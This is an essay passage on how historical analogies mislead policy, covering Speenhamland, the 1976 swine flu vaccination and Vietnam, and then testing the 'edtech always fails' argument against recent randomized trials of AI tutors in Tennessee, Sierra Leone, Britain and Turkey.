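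I think of a surgeon who promises a cure, knowing that the operation will only ease the pain.

The patient has a complaint even if the operation was worth having, because the surgeon took away the patient's choice. Residents have the same complaint if the council knew that 100 was unrealistic or didn't bother to check. Their complaint is much weaker if the council made an honest mistake, or if everyone understood the promise as sales talk.

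So a broken ideal can matter in itself, but it bears mainly on what promoters owe people and much less on whether to keep the technology. If a city let a cable company in on the promise of reviving local democracy and that didn't happen, the city has good grounds to reopen the contract, but the broken promise is no reason to rip out the cables. Residents who feel cheated may also not believe the next forecast, even if it is accurate, and the sum of 30 − 20 leaves out that harm.

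For a new proposal, the better course is to ask for agreement on different terms. Van de Poel explains that the informed consent doctors obtain from patients doesn't transfer well to new technologies, because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected, each of them would have a veto, and the information they need often doesn't exist yet. Van de Poel's conditions instead include informing people, getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, and letting those affected have a say in the experiment and withdraw from it.

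If nobody can know how the assemblies will turn out, the council can ask residents to approve a one-year trial, but it shouldn't ask them to vote for a revival of local democracy. The trial would include published attendance figures, a written reply to every recommendation and a second vote at the end. The council can deliver all of this regardless of what happened to cable television.

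## How poor comparisons have won policy debates

Presidents and their advisers have seldom worked through a comparison as slowly as the invented town council did. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's officials debated Vietnam largely by comparing it with Korea. In 1969 an aide warned Richard Nixon against a welfare reform by citing a decision that English magistrates had made in 1795. In 1976 health officials who feared a repeat of the 1918 flu persuaded Gerald Ford to offer the whole country a vaccine against an epidemic that never came. Some people at the time could see faults in each comparison.

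### Why weak comparisons persuade

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and the examples that come to mind easily are often unusual. *The least likely of times* (2005) describes studies in which researchers asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those asked for any instance made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about such an event in future. The others presumably knew that their example was unusual and allowed for it. Similarly, someone asked for a technology that failed will probably think of a spectacular failure and assume it is typical.

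People often miss a useful case that looks different on the surface, as the experiment with film plots showed. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) describes a 1980 experiment in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a very hard puzzle that only 10% solved. About 30% solved it after reading a story with the same kind of solution in a different setting, and about 90% did when the experimenters suggested using the story. Most people who read the story had it in memory but didn't think to use it, because it looked nothing like the puzzle. Psychologists have since disputed how general this pattern is, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In a political debate, the speaker chooses the comparison for everyone else, so a better case may never come up.

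A well-known name also lets a speaker leave out the assumption that matters most. Gentner and Smith give an example from 2002, when a US judge ordered Microsoft to include a rival's software with Windows. One person asked online whether every six-pack of Coke should now include a can of Pepsi. Another replied that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them only with Ford radios and tires. They disagreed about whether Microsoft had a monopoly, and the first person had assumed, without saying so, that it didn't.

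Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, found that people can accept the same comparison but understand it in incompatible ways. On the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and then to say who or what in the Second World War matched President Bush, the United States and other countries. Many couldn't do it. Of the 42 who gave full and usable answers, 21 cast Bush as Franklin Roosevelt and the United States as itself, 13 cast Bush as Churchill and the United States as Britain, and eight mixed the two.

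These readings suggest different things about what America should do. Britain declared war when Hitler invaded Poland, but the United States stayed out for two more years, until Japan bombed it. In a second experiment, Spellman and Holyoak gave each of 76 students one of several short histories of the war, all accurate but with different emphasis, and found that the emphasis could push students toward either reading. Among those who read the history featuring Roosevelt's America, 11 chose Roosevelt and America and one chose Churchill and Britain. Among those who read the one featuring Churchill's Britain, 11 chose Churchill and Britain and two chose Roosevelt and America.

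Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it would be no great exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments measured how students matched up the two wars, not whether the comparison made anyone favor fighting, so they don't test that claim.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich measured recommendations in three small studies, described in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. Despite their experience, they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

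In the third study, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. Gilovich added irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War details recommended stronger intervention than those who read the Vietnam details.

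Newer experiments with many more people have found smaller or less consistent effects. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments. In the first two, people read that either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or the soft Munich Agreement of 1938 had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read that the United States had been either harsh or conciliatory toward Iran over its nuclear program, and predicted what Iran would do. If the lesson carried over, readers of the Versailles text should have expected bad results from harshness, and readers of the Munich text should have expected them from softness.

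Only people who knew little about current events tended to follow that pattern. In the third experiment, people who read that American air strikes in 1998 had provoked the attacks of September 11 expected less from Italy's campaign against the Islamic State than did people who read that the strikes had prevented something worse. The fourth experiment compared Catalonia with Kosovo and found no effect. Across all 1,282 people, the effect was only 0.08 of a standard deviation and could have been due to chance. Among the less informed, it was about 0.24. The effect did not depend on whether people thought the past and present cases were alike, so a listener who rejects a comparison may still be influenced by it.

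Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, presented 4,444 Americans with invented crises set in 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Some read that the president justified a response by citing a historical event, such as Munich, and others read about the same response with no justification. The comparison raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and raised favorable views of the president's personal qualities by 14.2 points.

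But advice from government experts worked just as well as the analogies, so much of the effect may come from hearing any sensible reason. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), also reports that analogies persuade no better than other rational arguments. The researchers had expected past failures to persuade better than past successes, because people tend to dwell on bad news. They described the American intervention in Bosnia to some people as a success and to others as a failure, and found no evidence that the failure was more persuasive.

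Real speeches have had even less effect. Anil Menon and three colleagues, in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), showed people extracts from President Zelensky's appeals for Ukraine. Zelensky had reminded Britons of the Second World War, Americans of Pearl Harbor and September 11, and Germans and Israelis of the Holocaust. The extracts stirred emotions in all four countries but raised support for aid only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little.

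So a comparison by itself usually changes public opinion only a little. Most of these studies tested ordinary citizens or students, who didn't have to decide anything. The evidence on presidents and their advisers comes mainly from historians.

### Speenhamland and Nixon's welfare plan

In August 1969 Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan. It was meant to replace the main federal welfare program and extend help beyond single mothers without jobs to poor working families with two parents (Nixon Library, 2023). *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan* (Zelleke, 2019) gives the amounts as $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child. A family of four would get $1,600 a year if the head of the household worked or made a real effort to find work, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Other Welfare Reform*.

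*In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) describes how an English precedent entered the debate. Martin Anderson, who worked for Nixon's adviser Arthur Burns, circulated a short paper of extracts from *The Great Transformation*, a 1944 book by the social theorist Karl Polanyi. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire had decided that the parish would top up poor workers' wages to a level that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family.

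In Polanyi's account, this minimum income became the most a worker could expect to receive. If a farmer paid a worker eight shillings a week and the parish added four, the farmer could pay seven the next week and let the parish add five. Wages fell, hard work brought no reward, and the poor ended up worse off. Anderson thought Nixon's plan might do the same to Americans.

The argument failed at the first step, its claim about the past. That claim came from a Royal Commission report of 1834, whose evidence was mostly stories from parish officials, many of them clergymen. Almost nobody asked the people who had received the money. Block and Somers say that the commissioners did very little analysis and set out to confirm what they already believed. Later writers repeated the report's conclusion that relief had made the poor poorer, but disagreed about why. Free-market economists blamed the relief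 for making people idle, while Marx and Engels blamed farmers for using it to cut wages. Agreement between such bitter opponents must have made the claim seem reliable.

Starting with the economist Mark Blaug in the 1960s, historians re-examined the records and found that parishes had not used the Berkshire bread scale widely. Poverty was worst in the southeast, where rural industries were collapsing as manufacturing moved north, and it deepened when grain prices fell after 1815. On this account, relief spending rose because people were becoming poor, and the commissioners had mistaken an effect of poverty for its cause.

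The commissioners' successors also treated several kinds of relief as one. Block and Somers list eight, including public works, child allowances and winter payments to laid-off farm workers, which could hardly discourage work when there was none to do. The account of falling wages is also doubtful, because a farmer who cut wages risked losing the best workers to a parish within walking distance. It is more believable where a few landowners controlled a parish, but in one study of Oxford in 1831 only a quarter of parishes fully fit this description.

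Anderson's comparison failed because the two cases differed in critical ways, one of which he could have found in the book he was quoting. Polanyi had argued there that the episode could not be generalized because England then banned trade unions, and that without the ban the system might have raised wages. Americans in 1969 had legal unions and a federal minimum wage, which would have limited how far most employers could cut pay.

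The new history has limits too. Historians know what some fifteen thousand parishes spent in certain years, but not how they divided the money among different kinds of relief. Block and Somers also presented early versions of their paper to groups that study or promote a basic income. They make a strong case that the old story lacks support, but they don't show that a guaranteed income never affects work. By 1969, the federal government had begun to test that by paying guaranteed incomes to several hundred low-income families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania and comparing them with similar families who got nothing. That experiment and later ones found that people worked somewhat less, but the drop was far smaller than the collapse described in 1834.

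The comparison probably did not defeat Nixon's plan. The Correspondent's *The bizarre tale of President Nixon and his basic income bill* says that Anderson's paper "completely changed Nixon's mind." But according to the account Block and Somers quote, Anderson wrote it in mid-April, and Nixon still proposed the plan to the nation in August. The plan then died in the Senate, where its opponents had different aims, and some critics complained that the payments were too low, according to *Guaranteed Income* (2020). Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* dates the last attempt to 1972.

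Speenhamland probably mattered more later. Anderson used it again in a book attacking welfare, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb drew the same parallel in the 1980s and 1990s. Block and Somers think such writing helped to pass the 1996 law that ended poor American families' entitlement to assistance, but influence on the climate of opinion is much harder to check than a vote. After reports in December 2000 that Canada's prime minister was considering a guaranteed income, a newspaper there brought up Speenhamland within weeks.

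### Swine flu and 1918

In February 1976 a young Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of flu. He had a virus like one that circulates in pigs, and scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Doctors confirmed 13 serious cases at the base, including his, and blood tests suggested that a couple of hundred other soldiers had caught the virus. Nobody found it spreading anywhere else.

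In March David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating nearly everyone. David Mathews, the secretary of health, told the White House budget office that one million Americans were projected to die, roughly the toll of 1918 scaled up to a population twice as large. Ford announced the program on March 24, and Congress provided $135 million.

Vaccination began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and officials stopped the program because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Investigators counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people, 32 of them fatal. The vaccine's extra risk was a little under one case per 100,000 people. The recruit at Fort Dix was the only person known to have died in the outbreak.

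The claim about 1918 was true, but it didn't apply to the 1976 virus. Knowing that two viruses are related is little help in predicting how easily the new one will spread or how sick it will make people. The Fort Dix virus had died out in crowded barracks while an ordinary flu strain kept spreading. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed so many flu patients in 1918. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were better comparisons because they were more recent and medical care was more like that of 1976. Each had killed far fewer Americans than the 1918 pandemic.

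The forecast was poor because it gave no probability. Sencer wrote in his memo of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Richard Neustadt, a Harvard political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the program for the government in 1978 and found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%. Officials could read "strong possibility" as a much higher chance.

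It was still reasonable to make the vaccine. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and one pandemic in ten would be as deadly as 1918. The expected number of deaths from that case alone was

0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,

and $135 million was a modest price for protection against it. The decision went wrong by treating making the vaccine and giving it as one choice. At a meeting in March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody settled the question. Supporters of immediate vaccination had a serious reply, that flu can cross the country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. But by October the Southern Hemisphere had gone through its winter without a swine flu epidemic, and the plan had no point at which that news would change it.

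Even a very small chance of a million deaths can outweigh a known risk of one paralysis per 100,000 people, so the case against vaccinating in October 1976 is less clear than the program's reputation suggests. Because of that reputation, 1976 has itself become a precedent for people who doubt official flu warnings. That precedent would have misled them in 2009, when a new flu virus from pigs did cause a pandemic and killed about 12,000 Americans.

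### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In 1965 Johnson began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent American troops in large numbers. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), which concentrates on three precedents:

| Precedent | Lesson that officials drew | Used to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war | Fighting |
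| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops can save the southern half of a divided country, but may draw in China if they invade the north | Fighting, within limits |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army with better weapons can lose to Vietnamese communists, as the French did | Getting out |

Ghilani and colleagues note that when Harry Truman asked Congress to support the defense of South Korea in 1950, he cited "the fateful lesson of the 1930's." Fifteen years later, Korea in turn served as a lesson for Vietnam.

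Politicians often choose a precedent to sell a decision they have already made, so their speeches are weak evidence that the comparison shaped it. Khong looked at private meetings and memos and found officials using the same comparisons there. He also argued that the memory of the Korean War explains which option Johnson chose in Vietnam. A wish to stop communism could have justified heavy bombing from the start, or an invasion of North Vietnam. But Johnson's advisers remembered that China had entered the Korean War after American troops pushed into the north, and they preferred to raise the pressure slowly. Green and Armstrong report that Khong concluded that most of the early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts from analogies. Blair and colleagues still describe the influence of such comparisons on policymakers as contested.

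George Ball, the under secretary of state, explained in an October 1964 memo why Vietnam was not Korea. The United Nations had backed the defense of South Korea, and dozens of countries had helped. South Korea had a stable government and people ready to fight, while South Vietnam had an unstable government and a people tired from nearly twenty years of war. The Korean War had begun with a massive invasion across a border, but much of the fighting in Vietnam was an insurgency inside the south. This last difference is critical because the Americans and their allies stopped the invasion of Korea by holding a line, a tactic that doesn't work against fighters who already live behind the line.

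The comparison with Korea therefore failed because the conditions that had let American troops keep South Korea from falling were missing in Vietnam. The officials were right that the troops had done this, and broadly right about how. They also concluded from Korea that invading the north might bring in China, which was reasonable and doesn't depend on how the fighting in the south went.

The forecast was the weak step in the comparison with Munich. Henry Cabot Lodge, a former ambassador to South Vietnam who was about to return to the post, warned President Johnson in July 1965 that staying out of Vietnam was more likely than going in to start a third world war. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, communists also took Cambodia and Laos, but no world war followed.

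Ball preferred the comparison with France. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo to Johnson rejecting it. Bundy pointed out that France had been fighting a colonial war with weak governments and a divided public, while Americans largely supported their president. That was a fair description of 1965, but by 1968 the American public was divided too. A difference that depends on public opinion can disappear during a policy, so Bundy should have asked whether this one would last through three years of casualties. Ball's forecast proved right, though Americans never suffered a defeat like Dien Bien Phu. They won most of the large battles but failed to secure the south.

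### Known, unclear, presumed

Richard Neustadt, who had reviewed the swine flu program, and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials avoid mistakes like these, using swine flu and Vietnam as examples. According to War on the Rocks, they found that officials facing a crisis tended to jump straight to the question of what to do, and that any history they used was often a simple analogy from their own memories.

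Their remedy begins with the present. Before anybody mentions a precedent, officials write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. For the Fort Dix virus in March 1976 the list might have looked like this:

| | The Fort Dix virus |
|---|---|
| Known | One recruit had died; others at the base had caught it; health officials had not found it elsewhere; companies could make a vaccine by fall |
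| Unclear | Whether it would spread beyond the base, and how sick it would make people who caught it |
| Presumed | A relative of the 1918 virus would be as deadly; the vaccine would have no serious side effects |

Officials then list the likenesses and differences between the present case and each precedent that anyone has in mind. Here, both viruses came from the same family and killed healthy young men. But the 1918 virus was already spreading around the world when it became famous, and doctors then had no antibiotics. These differences bear directly on what is unclear, so officials who have written them down can no longer treat "1918" as an answer.

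Neustadt and May also advised officials to ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?", and to trace the issue back to its beginning on a timeline. They suggested testing presumptions by putting betting odds on them and by asking, as Alexander did, what new facts, by what date, would change your mind. Stating odds would have exposed the gap between "strong possibility" and 2%.

There is little evidence on whether the procedure improves decisions, though it sounds sensible. Neustadt and May taught it to officials and promised only small improvements. Green and Armstrong, who called it elaborate, searched for studies in 2004 and found hardly any evidence on how well analogies forecast, however people used them. Their own method, structured analogies, forecast better than unaided experts. It also involves listing similarities and differences, but it uses a fixed rule to make the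 forecast.

In experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, people who knew more about current events tended to be less swayed by a lesson from the past, which indirectly supports beginning with the present. The experiments give less support to the list of likenesses, because the lesson's influence didn't depend on whether people thought the cases were alike. A busy official could also fill in the columns to suit a decision already made. Bundy's memo on France carefully compared two cases and still reached the wrong conclusion.

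### Comparisons as questions

Officials still have reason to think about the past, because a comparison can show people what to find out even when it is a poor guide to what will happen. Gentner and Smith describe how researchers at MIT explain carbon dioxide in the air by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The water rises as long as more flows in than drains out, which suggests, correctly, that carbon dioxide will keep rising as long as emissions exceed what nature removes. The comparison also draws attention to a difference, since turning off a tap changes the water level quickly, while a change in emissions takes decades to show. Anyone planning to wait and see should worry about that delay.

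Using several precedents helps keep any single one from dominating. Gavin and Steinberg, reporting on a workshop of historians and officials, say that a single analogy is of little value to policymakers, but that several together, fitted to the problems they face, could give them a good deal of insight. In 1965 Johnson needed to know both what China would do, a question raised by Korea, and how long the public would tolerate a war, a question raised by Dien Bien Phu.

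Nixon treated Speenhamland in the same way at first. After he read Anderson's paper, he asked Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the adviser behind the welfare plan, whether Polanyi's history was accurate. Moynihan's staff then set out to learn what historians thought.

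## A tested example: a century of school technology and AI tutors

Nixon's advisers had to argue about their welfare plan before anyone had results from the guaranteed-income experiments. People arguing about AI tutors can already draw on dozens of trials of AI in education. We can therefore take one argument from failed precedents through all five steps and check the forecast it leads to.

The argument usually starts with the inventor Thomas Edison. In 1913 he said that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that motion pictures would completely change the school system within ten years, according to MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*. In 1922 he still expected film to replace textbooks, arguing that text was 2% efficient and film 100%. Promoters of radio, television, computers and online courses later expected each of these to remake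 schools. The argument's conclusion is that AI tutors will disappoint too, because schools still have teachers, classrooms and books.

Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, makes the careful version of this argument in *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools* (2025). Reich has never found a school system that "rapidly adopted a new digital technology and saw durable benefits," but leaves open whether AI will fail. Reich thinks that by 2035 we may find that AI is like the web, which schools keep using despite the risks, or like cellphones, which may call for tighter restrictions. Until then, Reich recommends that schools experiment modestly and admit that they are guessing.

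Another critic, Audrey Watters, calls the odds of success for AI tutors "non-existent" in Second Breakfast's *The Broken Record*, which lists revolutions that never came, from teaching machines to massive open online courses (MOOCs). Watters quotes the math educator Dan Meyer, who expects AI tutors to fall short for the same reason as MOOCs: "it's humans who help humans do hard things."

### Promises and results

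Edison was right that film could help people learn, but wrong that it would replace books. Television got a bigger trial. *Teachers and Machines* (1986), by the historian Larry Cuban, describes how American Samoa rebuilt its schools around televised lessons in the 1960s. By 1966 four out of five pupils there spent a quarter to a third of their class time watching these lessons, but by the end of the 1970s television had become a supplement to ordinary teaching.

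Radio lessons have often failed simply because children don't listen. When Sierra Leone closed its schools in 2020, researchers had teachers tutor some of 4,399 primary pupils live by phone. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning* reports that the calls had no effect on test scores, and that even among pupils who got them, one in three never listened to educational radio.

In 2012 John Hennessy, then the president of Stanford, predicted a "tsunami" from online courses. Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that about 3% of the participants in Harvard's and MIT's online courses finished them, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. The courses worked mostly for people who were already good at studying.

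Computers have the best record and the best evidence of the five. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes two decades of field experiments in which math practice software generally raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. At the top of that range, a pupil in the middle of the class moves up to about the 58th percentile, which is a real benefit but not a revolutionary one.

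So step 1 holds if the ideal is a transformed school, but it fails for computers if the ideal is that pupils learn somewhat more. People who recite the list from film to MOOCs tend to show that these technologies didn't transform schools, then talk as though they had shown that pupils didn't learn any more with them.

Some critics think Reich overstates even the first. Michael Horn co-wrote a 2008 book predicting that half of all American high school courses would be online by 2019, and Reich's *Failure to Disrupt* (2020) treats that forecast as a failure. Horn objects in his review, *Effort to Debunk Education Technology Falters by Overstating Its Own Case*, that Reich counted pupils at full-time virtual schools, when the forecast was about digital materials used mostly inside ordinary schools. He cites a 2019 survey in which 58% of teachers said they used education technology every day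 or most days.

Horn is right that Reich used the wrong measure. But a teacher who uses some software most days isn't teaching an online course, and Horn concedes that the survey hardly confirms the forecast. Horn also admits that the larger hope of reorganizing schools around each pupil's interests has had only limited success. Horn and Reich agree that schools were not transformed, but disagree about how far the technology spread.

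### Why it kept happening

Reich gives two main causes. Teachers at first use a new tool to do what they were already doing, and they need years of practice and coaching to find better uses for it. Also, well-off people gain most from almost every educational technology, even when it is free.

The first cause explains why a technology's early years are a poor guide to its later ones. Reich began teaching pupils to search the web in 2003, using a checklist of signs that a site was credible. The first peer-reviewed study of a method that worked didn't appear until 2019. It showed that novices using the usual techniques were very bad at telling truth from fiction online, while experts quickly left a page to see what other sites said about it. Teachers had spent nearly two decades on the wrong method, and Reich suspects that today's "AI literacy" courses have no better evidence behind them than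 the checklist did.

Meyer argues instead that pupils do hard things because another person helps them and notices whether they try, and that a technology that leaves them alone with a machine removes that help and attention. Among students who paid for their online courses, 46% finished, which loosely fits this idea because they too had something at stake. But those who paid were probably keener to begin with.

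Horn adds a third, the rules that schools work under. Reich cited a trial in which a math program called Teach to One failed to raise state test scores. Horn points to a second study, which found significant gains in places that judged schools by how much each pupil improved. Elsewhere, teachers had little reason to teach what a pupil had missed two years earlier.

These causes imply different forecasts for AI tutors. If teachers' habits are the obstacle, the gains should start small and grow. If pupils need people, a tutor they use alone should do little, but one a teacher builds into lessons might do well.

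### What AI changes

Older practice software could mark an answer wrong and show a prewritten hint. An AI tutor can discuss a pupil's specific mistake, at almost no cost per conversation. Discussing mistakes is a large part of what human tutors do. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 62nd percentile, but it often costs several thousand dollars a year per pupil.

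If computers did so little because they couldn't respond to a particular child's confusion, AI removes the cause of the shortfall and the precedents lose most of their force. If they did so little because children don't ask for help, AI's ability to respond doesn't solve the problem and the precedents still apply. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI* shows how hard it is to settle from history which explanation is right. It roughly estimates that efforts to spread technology through schools in poorer countries have had little lasting effect, and warns of the same for AI, but concedes that AI may be "categorically different."

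Reich also notes that schools chose to buy projectors and laptops, whereas AI is an "arrival technology" that reaches pupils whether or not schools adopt it. That describes the chatbot on a pupil's phone much better than an AI tutor, which a school district still has to buy, set up and fit into the day. The tutor faces the old obstacles to adoption, but the chatbot avoids them, so the question there is what pupils do with it when no teacher has planned anything.

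### Thirty minutes a week in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what is probably the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years ending in spring 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in math used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during the remedial sessions they already attended every day. Khan Academy set Khanmigo up to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers. The other grades carried on as usual, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

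The pupils with Khanmigo practiced about 30 minutes more a week on Khan Academy. Their math scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations a year over the two years, and by about 0.08 in the second, when teachers ran the program better. Gains of this size would move a median pupil to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The first year's effect alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

Khan Academy seems to work about as well without an AI tutor as with one. In the Tennessee trial, which included the AI tutor Khanmigo, each hour of practice raised scores by around 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of the site without the tutor found gains of 0.005 per hour in the average classroom and 0.009 in the most efficient ones. The comparison is indirect because no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off. Khanmigo may have added something, but the scores can be explained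 without it.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the site's founder, focuses on 0.14, the estimated effect on a pupil who stays in the program for the whole second year. This is higher than the average for everyone, which includes many pupils who had caught up, left the sessions and stopped practicing. The 0.14 assumes that those pupils kept no benefit after leaving, so it is the top of a plausible range for participants. A district deciding whether to buy the program for its remedial classes should expect something closer to 0.08.

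The records of what pupils typed to Khanmigo are more revealing than the scores. In the second year 96% of pupils tried it at least once. Yet the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. This is how the messages divide, with examples that the researchers paraphrased:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
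| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | "can you write an essay about the history of pizza" |

Pupils can be expected to give short answers to a tutor that asks questions, so the first row isn't necessarily a bad sign. Still, they put a mathematical thought into words in only about one message in seven.

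Khan Academy tried to increase use of the tutor during the trial. In January 2026 it made the tutor open by itself soon after an exercise loaded, but the share of exercises in which pupils wrote to it didn't noticeably change. Khan told Chalkbeat that the results highlighted "how much motivation matters." Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in throughout practice, but schools got that version only after the trial ended.

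A Stanford trial ran into the same problem with younger children. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), elementary pupils in two poor districts were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI reading tutor. Some worked alone, and others had someone beside them for encouragement, either an after-school worker or an older pupil who read well. In the district that used the tutor after school, children averaged about two minutes a week alone and three with a helper. In the district that used it in class, they averaged about five minutes alone and almost ten with a helper. Reading scores were no different.

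Children who did log on were more often already doing well, which fits Reich's second cause. But the result doesn't show that the tutor fails children who use it, since almost no children did. The result also counts a little against the simplest form of Meyer's explanation, because putting a person in the room was not enough, at least when that person was there to encourage the child and not to teach.

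### Twelve hours in Sierra Leone

Google got better results when teachers ran the lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers of those classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in half their math lessons. The teacher set the goals and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and then the class discussed what they had learned. The other teachers had the same training but taught as usual.

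The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more, enough to move an average pupil to the 60th percentile. Sixty-nine percent of their pupils completed the 12 hours the researchers requested. The result calls for caution because Google funded and analyzed a test of its own product, but an outside firm wrote the exams and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Ghahramani, 2026), translates the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion makes the result sound larger than it is, because it implies that a pupil in a poorer country typically gains only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so even a modest improvement counts as a lot of time. The margin of error is also wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations. At the low end, the same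 conversion gives about two months.

Pupils who were already good at math gained most. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. At that rate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, which is close to the result for struggling pupils in Tennessee. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test but only 1,423 with complete data.

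It isn't possible to say how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the classes that used it also got devices, work in pairs and a new lesson plan. The researchers write that this was not a "technological fix." Earlier trials, such as *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026), which took place in India, show that Khan Academy without AI can do very well when schools supervise its use.

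The phone calls of 2020 were a poor basis for predicting that the Gemini trial would fail, even though both took place in the same country. The calls reached children at home during a pandemic, while the Gemini lessons took place in school, with a teacher who noticed which children were working.

### When the tutor is good and the scores don't move

A British trial shows what an AI tutor can do once a pupil is in a conversation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the same Google team and the math site Eedi, covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the site offered either a written hint or a chat. The chat was with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model. A human tutor could edit each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent.

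The tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with almost no change. Most of their edits concerned pace or tone, because pupils got annoyed when the questions continued after they had understood. On the first question of the next topic, pupils who had chatted with LearnLM answered correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The gap between LearnLM and the human tutors could easily be due to chance, since its uncertainty range, −1.4 to +12.4 points, includes zero. LearnLM's advantage over hints is much more certain.

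A tutor can help students answer the next question without raising their exam scores. A newer study of Eedi's AI tutor found that it matched human tutors during the lesson but did not raise standardized test scores, according to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026).

The quality of the tutoring doesn't seem to be what holds pupils back. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutoring did as well as expert human tutoring in tests on 2,383 people studying questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. One of the AI tutors cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for human tutoring. However, people who volunteer to study for a graduate exam don't need to be persuaded to ask questions.

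### AI that makes pupils worse

None of the earlier technologies could do a pupil's homework. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam they took without help. Another group used a version that prompted them like a tutor, and they did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

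Tutoring tools can also hurt students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* describes a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Compared with other sections of the same course, access to a built-in AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and greatly reduced participation in the online course. The losses seem to have been larger for students whose parents had not gone to college.

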